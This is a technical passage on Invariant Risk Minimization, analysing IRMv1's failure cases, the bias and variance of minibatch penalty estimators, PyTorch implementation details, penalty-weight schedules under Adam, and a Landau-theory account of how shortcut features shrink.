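Kamath and colleagues give a case in which IRMv1 fails even with exact distributions, perfect optimization and an unlimited penalty weight, whereas all the failures so far come from a weight that is too small or a minimum that is hard to find. Inputs and label are $-1$ or $+1$. The stable input $X_1$ differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment, while the shortcut $X_2$ differs from it in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. For a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, subtracting one environment's zero-derivative condition from the other's leaves $2aw_1w_2 = w_2$, where $a = 0.8$ is the average of $X_1Y$. Either $w_2 = 0$, which gives the correct predictor $0.8X_1$ or zero, or $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, in which case the original conditions give $w_2 = \pm\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(4a^2)} = \pm 0.33$.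 The solution with $+0.33$ has a lower training loss than $0.8X_1$, so it solves the scalar version of the constrained problem. Its squared loss in the test environment is 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the exact IRM problem. Ordinary training gives the shortcut a coefficient of only 0.25, and this rises smoothly towards 0.33 in the IRMv1 solution as $\lambda$ increases from zero, so a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. As the previous section explained, further training environments of the same kind cannot rule this solution out, and it keeps its lower training loss as long as $X_2$ differs from the label in less than 28% of cases in each. These extra solutions exist only when $X_1$ differs from the label in less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of cases, so the original Colored MNIST, at 25%, does not show the problem.

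## Statistical analysis: estimating the penalty from minibatches

The exact calculations assumed known distributions. A training run has only examples, and at each step it usually sees a small random batch of them from each environment. Write $d_i$ for the scalar derivative of the loss on a single example:

$$d_i = \Phi(x_i)\,\ell'(\Phi(x_i), y_i).$$

Over the whole environment, $d_i$ has mean $g$ (the scalar derivative, here without its subscript) and variance $v$. The average of $d_i$ over a batch is an unbiased estimate of $g$, but its square overestimates the penalty, $g^2$, on average.

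### Squaring a batch average

With $b$ independent examples, the batch average $\bar d$ has mean $g$ and variance $v/b$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar d^{\,2}] = g^2 + \frac{v}{b}.$$

With $g = 0.05$, $v = 1$ and $b = 32$, the expected square is 0.034, while the true penalty is 0.0025.

A constant error would do no harm, because constants have no gradient. But $v$ depends on $\Phi$, so training minimizes it along with the penalty. Since $\mathbb{E}[d_i^2] = g^2 + v$, we can write the expected square as

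$$g^2 + \frac{v}{b} = \Big(1 - \frac1b\Big)\,g^2 + \frac1b\,\mathbb{E}[d_i^2].$$

The last term is the penalty IRMv1 would impose if every example were its own environment. It penalizes the model unless 1.0 is the best multiplier for each example separately. When labels are noisy, a model can meet that condition only by outputting zero or memorizing the labels.

In the running example with inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, this error reverses the ranking of the predictors. For "predict $X_1$", $d_i$ is the product of $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$, up to sign. The variance of $d_i$ is $s^2$, which is 100 in one training environment and 400 in the other. For the compromise that ordinary training finds, the variances are 18 and 37, because its errors are much smaller. With batches of 32 from each environment, the summed penalties are as follows.

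| Predictor | True penalty | Added by squaring | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$ | 0.17 | 1.72 | 1.89 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising $\lambda$ would now push training away from the right predictor. The estimated penalty is lower for $X_1$ than for the compromise only when each batch has more than about 2,600 examples per environment.

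In classification, the extra term affects the model's confidence. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) derives the IRMv1 gradient of a logistic model for a single example ($b = 1$). This gradient is the ordinary gradient times a coefficient that can turn negative when $\lambda$ is large, so training may alternate between fitting the example and undoing that fit. According to the paper, a large $\lambda$ keeps predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

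Let $m$ be the logit times the label ($-1$ or $+1$), so that $d = -m/(1 + e^m)$. For positive $m$, $d^2$ rises until $m = 1.28$, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 78%, and then falls back towards zero. The extra term therefore pushes the logit towards zero when that probability is below 78%, and pushes the model towards certainty when it is above 78%.

### Multiplying independent halves

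The bias comes from multiplying an example's derivative by itself. To avoid this, the split-batch estimator divides the batch into two halves, averages $d_i$ in each, and multiplies the two averages $A$ and $B$. Since the halves are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}[AB] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B] = g^2.$$

Training uses the gradient of this product with respect to the parameters of $\Phi$, and that is unbiased as well. By the product rule and independence,

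$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla(AB)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla B] + \mathbb{E}[B]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla A] = 2g\,\nabla g = \nabla(g^2).$$

This step assumes that we can exchange differentiation and expectation, which holds for the usual losses under mild conditions. For the squared batch average, the expected gradient is $\nabla(g^2) + \nabla v/b$. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) gives the same argument for the value of the penalty. The proof also requires the two halves of the batch to be independent once the model is fixed. Batch normalization violates this independence because it rescales a network's activations using statistics of the whole batch.

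The price is noise. With 16 examples in each half, the standard deviation of $AB$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4g^2v}{b} + \frac{4v^2}{b^2}} = 0.065,$$

or 26 times the quantity it estimates. If the half-batch averages are roughly normal, about 49% of the estimates are negative.

A better use of the same 32 examples is to average the products of all pairs of distinct examples. Statisticians call this a U-statistic:

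$$U = \frac{1}{b(b-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} d_i d_j = \bar d^{\,2} - \frac{\hat v}{b},$$

where $\hat v$ is the usual sample variance with $b - 1$ in the denominator. The right-hand side is the naive estimate minus an estimate of its bias. $U$ is also the average of $AB$ over every way of splitting the batch into halves, so it is less noisy than any single split. Its standard deviation in the example is 0.048.

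The 2019 paper gives another estimate. It takes two minibatches of size $b$ from the same environment, multiplies the derivative for the $k$-th example in one by that for the $k$-th example in the other, and adds up the $b$ products. Each product has mean $g^2$, so the sum has mean $b\,g^2$. Implementing the formula as printed therefore multiplies the effective penalty weight by $b$, so doubling the batch size doubles that weight. Arjovsky repeats the formula unchanged in his thesis.

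Dividing by $b$ corrects the scale but leaves more noise than necessary. At $g = 0$, the average of the paired products has standard deviation $v/\sqrt b$, while the product of the two batch averages has standard deviation $v/b$. For two batches of 16, these are $0.25v$ and $0.0625v$. The product of averages is the mean of all 256 cross products, while the printed formula uses only 16 of them.

| Estimate from 32 examples | Mean (truth 0.0025) | Standard deviation |
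|---|---|---|
| Squared batch average | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Product of two half-batch averages | 0.0025 | 0.065 |
| All pairs of distinct examples | 0.0025 | 0.048 |
| 16 paired products, averaged | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The figure of 0.048 for the squared average assumes that batch averages are normally distributed. On a single batch, squaring the average has a smaller root-mean-square error (0.057) than splitting the batch. Splitting does better over a long run because gradient descent averages out independent noise over many steps, but not bias. If the model changes slowly, the mean of about 700 split-batch estimates has a standard deviation below 0.0025.

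The same correction has appeared recently in unrelated fields. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026) uses the all-pairs form for one of its two losses. For the other, it describes the split-batch form as a remedy for the positive bias that squaring adds, which is proportional to the variance of the gradient noise. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) measures the size of gradients in language models with a product of this kind, and smooths it with a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each step. In the 32-example case, such smoothing would cut the standard deviation from 0.065 to about 0.010, still four times the true penalty.

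### Negative estimates

A negative estimate looks wrong for a quantity that is a square, but it does no harm in gradient descent, which uses only the gradient. Replacing negative values with zero brings a bias back. At $g = 0$, with normal averages, the mean of the clamped estimate is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{v}{b},$$

about 64% of the bias that splitting was supposed to remove. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* clamps its all-pairs estimate for stability, and notes that clamping the split-batch estimate costs some bias.

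Some methods can't use negative penalty estimates because they accept only non-negative losses. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes one such optimizer, which balances the risk against several penalties, and offers two workarounds. One adds a constant large enough to make the estimates non-negative, which doesn't change the gradients. The other multiplies negative estimates by a negative constant $-C$, with $C$ between 0.0001 and 1. The paper warns that this second workaround inflates the expected penalty and may destabilize training. At $C = 1$, it takes the absolute value of the estimate, whose mean at $g = 0$ is $4v/(\pi b)$, so the bias is 27% larger than that of plain squaring.

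### The penalty function in Appendix D

The short PyTorch program in Appendix D of the 2019 paper uses the product of averages instead of the printed formula. Its penalty function takes two arguments. `losses` holds one loss per example, computed after multiplying the model's output by the dummy classifier, and `dummy_w` is the dummy classifier.

The first line of the function averages every second loss, `losses[0::2]`, and computes the derivative of that average with respect to `dummy_w`. PyTorch returns a list with one entry per variable, so a final `[0]` extracts the only entry. The second line does the same for the remaining losses, `losses[1::2]`. The last line returns `(g1 * g2).sum()`. This sum has a single term when the dummy classifier is a scalar, and would be the inner product of the two gradients if it were a vector of ones. The training loop shuffles the examples before each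 call, so the two halves are random.

Both derivative calls carry the option `create_graph=True`. To differentiate, PyTorch keeps a record, called the graph, of the operations that produced a number. By default it discards the record after use and returns the derivative as a plain number with no connection to $\Phi$. But the penalty has to change $\Phi$, so the program must differentiate the derivative again, this time with respect to the parameters of $\Phi$:

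$$\nabla g = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\ell' + \Phi\,\ell''\big)\,\nabla\Phi\big].$$

The `create_graph` option tells PyTorch to also record the first differentiation, so that its result can be differentiated again. Without this option, the second call raises an error because the record is gone. Setting only `retain_graph` is a more dangerous mistake, because it keeps the old record without creating a new one. Training then runs normally and reports a penalty, but the penalty has no effect on the model. A user of DomainBed, a code library for comparing methods of this kind, suspected this mistake in another gradient penalty, IGA. The code quoted in Lightrun's *IGA implementation* does request its gradients with `retain_graph` alone.

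The dummy classifier stays at 1.0 because the optimizer updates only the parameters of $\Phi$. PyTorch must still treat `dummy_w` as a variable to differentiate with respect to it.

For a single output, a program can avoid the second differentiation by computing each example's derivative $d_i$ directly, as $\Phi(\Phi - Y)$ for the squared loss or $h(\sigma(h) - t)$ for cross-entropy with logit $h$. It then needs only ordinary backpropagation. It can also compute the all-pairs estimate with little extra computation, from the sum of the $d_i$ and the sum of their squares.

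### Programs that square and programs that split

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released for Colored MNIST squares a single average over all 25,000 images of an environment at every step, without splitting them. For the shape-only classifier of the previous section, $v$ is 0.226, so the extra term is about 0.000009. This bias is negligible, roughly a thousandth of the colour-only classifier's penalty of 0.0075. If the same function is used with batches of 32, the extra term becomes 0.007, almost as large as the penalty that is supposed to expose the shortcut.

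DomainLab, another library for training on several environments, splits each minibatch in two, according to MarrLab's *Trainer IRM*. By contrast, the IRMv1 baseline in *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) squares the derivative directly, with $\lambda$ between $10^{14}$ and $5 \times 10^{15}$. According to the paper, weights this large were needed to bring the penalty up to the scale of the cross-entropy.

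At $\lambda = 10^{14}$, the term $v/b$ for the shape-only classifier would be more than a billion times the cross-entropy, even with 25,000 examples per batch. In minibatch training, a squared penalty can be as small as the paper implies only if nearly every example has a derivative close to zero. This happens when the logits collapse or when the network has memorized its labels, and in either case the baseline is weak evidence about how IRMv1 performs under better conditions.

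### A network that memorizes its training set

The penalty shrinks with the training risk, as the bound in the derivation section implies, so no estimator helps if the model has overfitted the training data. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model with zero loss on all training examples solves the exact IRM problem, even if the model uses shortcuts. Such a model also solves IRMv1.

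Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but it can get close enough to make the penalty negligible. If a network gives every training example a logit of size 10 with the right sign, the derivative is about $-0.00045$ and the penalty is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Even multiplied by $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the penalty is only about 0.002.

To see whether this happens in practice, Lin and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST without the penalty and recorded what it would have been. They also measured the share of test predictions that were vulnerable to a change in the shortcut. Early in training, both numbers rose as the network learned to use colour. The penalty then fell to zero as the network memorized its training examples, while 60% to 70% of the predictions remained vulnerable. The penalty reached zero sooner in wider networks and with less data. When they trained with the penalty,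 it again fell to zero, while 20% to 40% of the predictions remained vulnerable.

The effect on accuracy is large in an experiment where the same network was trained on random subsets of Colored MNIST and tested on data with the relation between colour and label reversed.

| Training images | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no colour in the data | 72.5% | 70.2% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
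| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 69.1% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 63.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary training | 10.8% | 11.1% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 is barely better than ordinary training, although the images still contain enough information for 64%.

Training accuracy shows that memorization is involved. A classifier using only colour and shape can reach at most 85% accuracy on the pooled training labels, because the rest is noise. With 10,000 images and no other regularization, IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy in training and 21.8% in the test environment. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, raised test accuracy to 49.8% at its best useful setting, and adding early stopping raised it to 50.7%. Stronger weight decay reduced the network to random guessing.

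The Bayesian method replaces the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers. It fits one Gaussian distribution of last-layer weights to the pooled data and one to each environment. The penalty in an environment is the average amount by which classifiers drawn from its own distribution outperform classifiers drawn from the pooled distribution on that environment's data. Both draws use the same random noise, so much of it cancels in the difference. If the features contain no shortcut, the distributions should agree and the penalty should vanish as the data grow.

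In practice this method is similar to IRMv1. To save time, Lin and colleagues obtain each environment's mean by taking a single gradient step from the pooled mean. A small gradient step lowers the risk by about the step size times the squared gradient, so the new penalty is roughly a gradient penalty averaged over randomly perturbed classifiers. Yoshida and Naganuma implement the method this way, averaging the IRMv1 loss over five draws of noisy parameters. It plausibly helps because a network can drive the gradient to zero more easily at one classifier than at many nearby ones. Training took modestly longer than with IRMv1, 1.5 times as long for the small network on Colored MNIST and 1.1 times as long for a larger image network, whose last layer is a small part of the whole.

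The benefit shrinks as the amount of data grows. With all 50,000 images it was 2.5 points, and Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found less than one point at that size in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*. They did confirm the effect of width. Nearly all the IRM methods they tested lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when the hidden layers grew beyond the usual 390 units, and the Bayesian method was among the three least affected.

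### Sampling noise in the data set

A small data set also causes problems for models too simple to memorize it. Lin and colleagues fitted a linear model with four coefficients, too few to memorize hundreds of noisy examples, to a regression much like the running example. The test error of IRMv1 rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500. The error of the Bayesian version rose only to 3.86, and that of a model trained without the shortcut stayed near 1.

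The likely cause is that the penalty compares environments using uncertain estimates. With $n$ examples from an environment, the estimate of $g$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{v/n}$. Splitting batches does not reduce this error, because both halves come from the same data set.

On Colored MNIST this error is too small to explain the collapse in the table. With 5,000 images, or 2,500 per environment, the colour-only classifier's derivatives of $\pm 0.087$ are six to eight standard errors from zero. That is enough data to detect the shortcut, but the network keeps the penalty low by memorizing the training images. More data would help in both experiments, while a smaller network would help only on Colored MNIST.

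Kamath and colleagues study sampling noise without any training, using the shifted percentages described earlier, which left only the zero predictor in the constrained problem. That result depends on the third environment. Any predictor that respects the symmetry of the task is described by two numbers, and each environment adds one equation they must satisfy. With two environments, small errors in the percentages move the solution only a little. Three equations in two unknowns generally have only the zero solution once the percentages are slightly off. More environments therefore make the exact constraint more fragile on real data, even though the identification theorems require more of them.

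A finite $\lambda$ allows small violations, and the variance $v$ roughly indicates how large $\lambda$ can be. On a fresh data set, even the right predictor has an expected squared derivative of $v/n$. For the shape-only classifier, this adds $0.226\,\lambda/n$ to the objective, while the useless zero predictor has a cross-entropy 0.131 higher. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about $0.58n$, noise alone can give the zero predictor a lower objective, unless a small adjustment of the model cancels the noise. With 25,000 images per environment, this limit on $\lambda$ is about 14,500, well below the largest penalty weights people try.

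Kamath and colleagues also suggest relaxing the exact constraint, so that a classifier counts as optimal in an environment if its risk is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best. They leave open how to train this version when the classifier can be nonlinear.

Arjovsky and colleagues suspected a finite-sample problem in their own Colored MNIST model. At a given logit, the frequency of each label was similar across environments, except at the most extreme logits. Few images have such logits, so the data contain little evidence about small differences there. The differences may also remain because the scalar penalty is a single weighted average, which lets errors at different logits cancel.

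### Experiments with batch size

Zhang and colleagues found that smaller batches worked better, although the formula $g^2 + v/b$ suggests that larger ones should be safer for a program that squares the minibatch gradient. Most earlier experiments on Colored MNIST had used all 50,000 images at every step. Reducing the batch to 1,024 raised the accuracy of IRMv1 from 67.1% to 68.3%, averaged over 19 test environments with different strengths of the colour shortcut. The gap between its best and worst test environments shrank from 3.4 points to 2.0. The gain in accuracy is small but clear, given standard deviations of about 0.3 points over ten runs.

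They attribute the improvement from smaller batches to optimization. Noise from small batches can help gradient descent leave poor local minima, which the IRMv1 objective has even in tiny problems. Three techniques for improving large-batch training gained less, between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Smaller batches also helped all six other IRM methods they tested. One of these, IRM-Game, gives each environment its own classifier and has no squared gradient to estimate, yet it improved from 65.7% to 67.7%, so a change in the penalty's bias cannot fully explain the improvement. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, which may account for part of the gain.

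Accuracy can miss the effect of the extra variance term because it depends only on the sign of the logit. If the term shrinks all the logits without changing their signs, the predicted probabilities move towards 50% but accuracy stays the same. An experiment would separate the effect of the estimator from that of the optimizer if it varied the batch size, compared the squared-gradient estimator with the split-batch one, and recorded cross-entropy as well as accuracy.

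## Code and training experiments: when and how the penalty weight is raised

Programs that train with IRMv1 rarely keep the penalty weight λ constant. They start with a value so small that the penalty has almost no effect on training, then jump to the full value at a step set by the option `penalty_anneal_iters`. The weight therefore increases abruptly, although "annealing" usually means a gradual decrease.

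### The Colored MNIST training loop

The script that Arjovsky and colleagues released for Colored MNIST runs for 501 steps, with a penalty weight λ of 1 for the first 190 and about 91,257 after that. The adapted version that Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel published for *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021) raises the weight at the same step, but to 191,257.

At each step the program computes the cross-entropy and the penalty, which is the squared scalar derivative, in both training environments and averages each over the two. The loss is the average cross-entropy, plus weight decay of 0.0011 times the sum of the squared parameters, plus λ times the average penalty. If λ is greater than 1, the program divides the whole loss by λ to keep the gradients "in a reasonable range", according to a comment in the code. The optimizer is Adam.

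A penalty weight of λ = 1 hardly differs from no penalty. For the model that combines colour and shape, the mean penalty is about 0.003 and the mean loss is 0.354, so the penalty makes up about 1% of the objective.

### What the division changes

Write $R$ for the mean risk, $P$ for the mean penalty and $\rho\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for the weight decay. After the switch the program minimizes

$$\frac{R + \rho\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda P}{\lambda} = P + \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(R + \rho\lVert\theta\rVert^2\big).$$

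Dividing the loss by the penalty weight of 191,257 changes the size of the gradient without moving the minimum. The penalty then has a weight of 1, and the risk and weight decay have 1/191,257 of their previous weight.

Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient. Without the division, the penalty's part of each step would become 191,257 times larger at the switch, and training would almost certainly diverge. The division keeps the penalty's part moderate but makes the risk's part nearly vanish. Over the remaining 311 steps, the risk's total weight is 311/191,257, less than 0.2% of its weight in one ordinary step. Plain gradient descent would in effect learn from the labels for 190 steps and then minimize only the penalty.

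### How Adam reacts

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. If $G$ is the current gradient, the updates are

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,G, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,G^2,$$

and the parameter moves by the learning rate times $-m/\sqrt{v}$, after a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. If someone multiplies the loss by a constant from the first step on, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ change by the same factor and the step stays the same (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). So for Adam, dividing the loss by λ would make no difference if λ never changed. It matters only because the averages still contain gradients from before the switch.

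The average $m$ covers about the last ten steps, and $v$ about the last thousand, which is longer than the entire Colored MNIST run. If the division leaves a gradient one tenth as large as before, $m$ still points mostly in the direction of ordinary training for about 20 steps. After that the direction is right, but the steps are too short because $\sqrt v$ still reflects the old, larger gradients. Adam moves at 11% of the speed it would have with fresh averages fifty steps after the switch, and at 17% at the end of the run. The real gradient shrinks further as the penalty approaches zero, so the actual percentages are probably lower.

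Without the division, the steps become too large instead, because the gradient jumps up and $m$ follows within about ten steps while $v$ lags behind. If the new gradient is much larger than the old one and keeps its direction, the steps grow to 2.8 times the learning rate after a switch at step 190, and to 4.2 times after a switch at step 500.

At the switch step, DomainBed creates a new Adam optimizer instead of dividing the loss because, according to a comment in its code, Adam handles the sharp jump in gradient size badly. This resets Adam's running averages, so the first step after the switch moves each parameter by the learning rate, however large the gradient is. The two programs therefore train differently after the switch even with the same λ, and a switch step that works in one may not work in the other.

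### Why the penalty comes late

Researchers usually give two reasons for raising the penalty weight late in training. The network has to learn useful features before the penalty can affect which ones it uses, and a network that outputs zero for every image already has zero penalty. A small calculation shows how the outcome depends on the starting point.

Take the two-input version of Colored MNIST with squared loss. The predictor is $aX_1 + bX_2$, where $X_1$ is shape, $X_2$ is colour, and inputs and labels are $-1$ or $+1$. Shape is right 75% of the time, and colour 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the environment. Let $q$ be the mean of the two scalar derivatives. The mean penalty is then

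$$P = q^2 + 0.01\,b^2(1 - a)^2, \qquad q = a^2 + b^2 - \tfrac12 a - 0.7\,b\,(1 - a).$$

It is zero only at $(0, 0)$ and at $(0.5, 0)$, which is the right predictor.

Ordinary training ends at $(0.29, 0.60)$, where $q$ is already zero because no common rescaling could lower the total risk. Descent on the penalty alone roughly follows the curve $q = 0$ in the direction that reduces the second term. It passes near $(0.40, 0.50)$, $(0.52, 0.30)$ and $(0.54, 0.10)$ and ends at $(0.5, 0)$. Minimizing the penalty alone can therefore move the model from the shortcut to the right predictor. This matters because the division has nearly removed the risk from the objective.

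A newly initialized model that starts close to $(0, 0)$ moves toward zero instead, because the penalty has its other minimum there. The risk term still pushes the weights away from zero, but when λ is large it shifts the minimum only slightly.

Starting from the ordinary solution, plain gradient descent needs hundreds of steps after the penalty weight is raised, because near $(0.5, 0)$ the penalty's curvature is over 200 times smaller in one direction than in the other. A real network has far more parameters, and training it this way is not guaranteed to reach as good a solution as it does here.

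### A program without a switch

The short program in Appendix D of the 2019 paper has no switch. It minimizes the penalty plus $10^{-5}$ times the squared error from the first step, a constant ratio of 100,000. (The squared error there lacks the factor of one half, so in the convention used here λ is 200,000.)

The model is linear, with two stable inputs and two shortcuts, and all four coefficients start at 1. The correct values are 1 for the stable inputs and 0 for the shortcuts, so two coefficients are right before training begins. More importantly, the model starts far from zero. With exact distributions, the penalty alone moves the coefficients towards the right rule, and after the program's 50,000 steps the shortcut coefficients are about 0.02. Over the whole run, the risk contributes the equivalent of half an ordinary step. The example demonstrates the penalty, but it is not evidence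 that a deep network could be trained without the switch in penalty weight.

### Experiments on timing

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes an independent attempt from the time to reproduce the Colored MNIST result by someone who had not found the original code. The most common failure came from setting the penalty weight too high. The network then gave the same output for every image, accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments, and training never recovered. When the weight was too low, the model behaved like an ordinarily trained one, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the test environment.

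The most important remedy was to start with the penalty weight λ at 0 and raise it a little in every epoch (one pass through the data). This gave over 70% accuracy in training and over 60% in the test environment, though runs with some random seeds still failed. The author later found the original code, which raises the weight abruptly rather than gradually, and concluded that the key is to begin with ordinary training.

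Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) tested the timing most directly in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. They proposed V-REx, a rival penalty on the variance of the risks across environments, and trained it on the same schedule as IRMv1. On Colored MNIST, they varied the epoch at which the penalty weight jumps. Both methods were very sensitive to the timing, and the best results came from a jump after roughly 100 epochs. Each epoch is a single step because every step uses all the images. A schedule based on exponential decay did significantly worse than the jump, although accuracy stayed above 50%.

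They explain the optimum by two opposing effects. Before the network has learned predictive features, the penalty pushes its output towards a constant. Once the network has begun to memorize its training images, both penalties become ineffective, as Lin and colleagues also found for IRMv1.

Within a few epochs, the ordinarily trained network reached 85% accuracy in training and 15% in the test environment, which is what colour alone would give. Its accuracy on grey images continued to improve after that, so it was still learning shapes while its predictions followed colour. Raising the penalty weight later therefore gives the network time to learn shapes that it can use instead of colour.

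From this, Krueger and colleagues propose raising the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to widen, a rule that needs no test environment. Their validation images had the same average link between colour and label as the training images. As before, training accuracy above 85% indicates memorization. They present the rule as a hypothesis because they found it by looking at Colored MNIST runs and did not test it on another task.

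In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested nine penalties on Colored MNIST, varying the number of epochs of ordinary training before applying each one. Final test accuracy depended strongly on that number, so this sensitivity is not specific to IRMv1.

There is good evidence for a period of ordinary training before the penalty weight is raised. The evidence that a sudden jump works better than a gradual rise is weak, because the replication succeeded with a gradual rise, and neither it nor the REx experiments varied the shape of the schedule while holding everything else fixed. No one separated the effect of the timing from that of the optimizer either. Krueger and colleagues describe dividing the loss as a proportional cut in the learning rate, which is accurate for plain gradient descent, but with Adam the effect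 depends on how long the old gradient averages last.

### An expansion in the weight of the shortcut

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues used Landau theory, from physics, to study how the final value of the penalty weight λ affects a model's use of a shortcut. Landau theory describes how a magnet loses its magnetization as it warms up, by writing the energy in powers of the magnetization and keeping only the first few terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the energy with the training objective, the magnetization with the weight on a feature, and the temperature with the strength of the penalty.

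Their simplest model has one feature $X$ and two parameters. The representation multiplies the feature by $w$ and the last layer multiplies the result by $\theta$, so the feature's weight in the prediction is $\beta = w\theta$. With $c_e = \mathbb{E}[X^eY^e]$ and $q_e = \mathbb{E}[(X^e)^2]$, the scalar derivative is $g_e = -c_e\beta + q_e\beta^2$. Squaring it and averaging over environments gives

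$$P(\beta) = A\beta^2 - 2B\beta^3 + C\beta^4,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the averages of $c_e^2$, $c_eq_e$ and $q_e^2$.

Because $\beta$ is a product of two parameters, these terms are of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the parameters. The main prediction depends on the absence of a second-order term.

Near zero, second-order terms decide whether a feature enters the model. Apart from a constant, the ordinary objective there is $-\bar c\,w\theta + \tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2 + \theta^2)$, where the bar denotes an average over environments and $\mu$ is the strength of the weight decay. If $|\bar c|$ is greater than $\mu$, zero is unstable and the feature's weight grows. A penalty with a suitable second-order term can make zero stable again, but the IRMv1 penalty cannot, however large the penalty weight λ is.

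Wang and colleagues solve a simplified model exactly, with one penalty of second order (strength $\lambda_2$) and one of fourth order (strength $\lambda_4$):

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature changes between environments. With $a = 0.5$, $m = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the feature has weight 0.133 without a penalty. A second-order penalty removes it at $\lambda_2 = 1.05$. A fourth-order penalty reduces the weight to 0.024 at $\lambda_4 = 10$ and 0.003 at $\lambda_4 = 100$, but never to zero.

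For IRMv1 itself the same conclusion follows in a few lines. The smallest value of $w^2 + \theta^2$ for a given $\beta$ is $2|\beta|$, so for positive $\beta$ the best achievable objective is, up to a constant,

$$F(\beta) = -(\bar c - \mu)\,\beta + \tfrac12\,\bar q\,\beta^2 + \lambda P(\beta).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the slope of $P$ is zero, so the slope of $F$ is $-(\bar c - \mu)$ for every λ. If $\bar c > \mu$, a small enough positive $\beta$ therefore gives a lower $F$ than $\beta = 0$. For large λ, the minimum near zero lies at about $(\bar c - \mu)/(\bar q + 2\lambda A)$. The remaining weight on the shortcut shrinks as $1/\lambda$, faster than under the cube-root law of the running example, where a stable feature is also present.

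The expansion explains gradual shrinkage well, but its leading term depends on the average of $c_e^2$, not its variance across environments, so it shrinks a perfectly stable feature just as it shrinks a shortcut. Only the later terms distinguish the two. If $c_e$ and $q_e$ are the same in every environment, the full expansion equals $P = \beta^2(q\beta - c)^2$, which has a second zero at the correct coefficient $c/q$. Close to $\beta = 0$, the theory applies equally to the collapse to a constant output and the removal of shortcuts.

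### Why a larger weight can first strengthen the shortcut

The sixth-order term of the IRMv1 penalty is negative when $c_e$, $q_e$ and $\beta$ are positive, and the eighth-order term is positive. Wang and colleagues predict from these signs that the shortcut's weight may not fall steadily as λ rises, and that it may drop sharply at a large λ.

Colour in Colored MNIST provides an example. Consider a model that sees only colour, with squared loss, $c_e$ equal to 0.8 and 0.6, $q_e = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$. Then $P = \beta^2\big((\beta - 0.7)^2 + 0.01\big)$. These are the weights at the lowest point of $F$:

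| λ | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on colour | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Weight decay holds the coefficient on colour at 0.50, below the value near 0.7 at which colour is almost correctly scaled in both environments. A moderate penalty weight λ raises the coefficient towards that value, which increases the reliance on colour. At λ ≈ 21, the minimum near zero becomes lower than the one near 0.7, and the best coefficient drops from 0.68 to 0.02.

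The upper minimum survives at every larger λ, so the same λ can give two different models depending on the schedule. Gradient descent that starts from the ordinary solution would stay near 0.68, while a run that starts near zero with the full penalty would stay near zero. Adding shape as a second input changes this, because it opens the route to the right predictor described above.

### Tests of the expansion

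Wang and colleagues first tested the second-order prediction directly by measuring how well a shortcut has to predict the label before a model begins to use it. Penalties without a second-order term barely changed this threshold, while those with one raised it by the predicted amount, to within five millionths.

They then followed whole paths of λ in the two-parameter type of model. The data had one stable feature, one shortcut and four pure noise features, in four training environments with either 256 or 8,192 examples each. The shortcut's relation to the label was reversed in the test environments. Each run took 3,000 steps of full-batch Adam, with five random seeds. As predicted, the paths for IRMv1 were non-monotonic, whereas V-REx, which also has a fourth-order leading term in this setting, shrank the shortcut gradually.

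Networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units gave broadly similar results on the larger data sets. The values of λ at which the changes occurred varied between networks, as did the behaviour at large λ for penalties with strong higher-order terms. The expansion predicts the type of path better than it predicts a usable value of λ.

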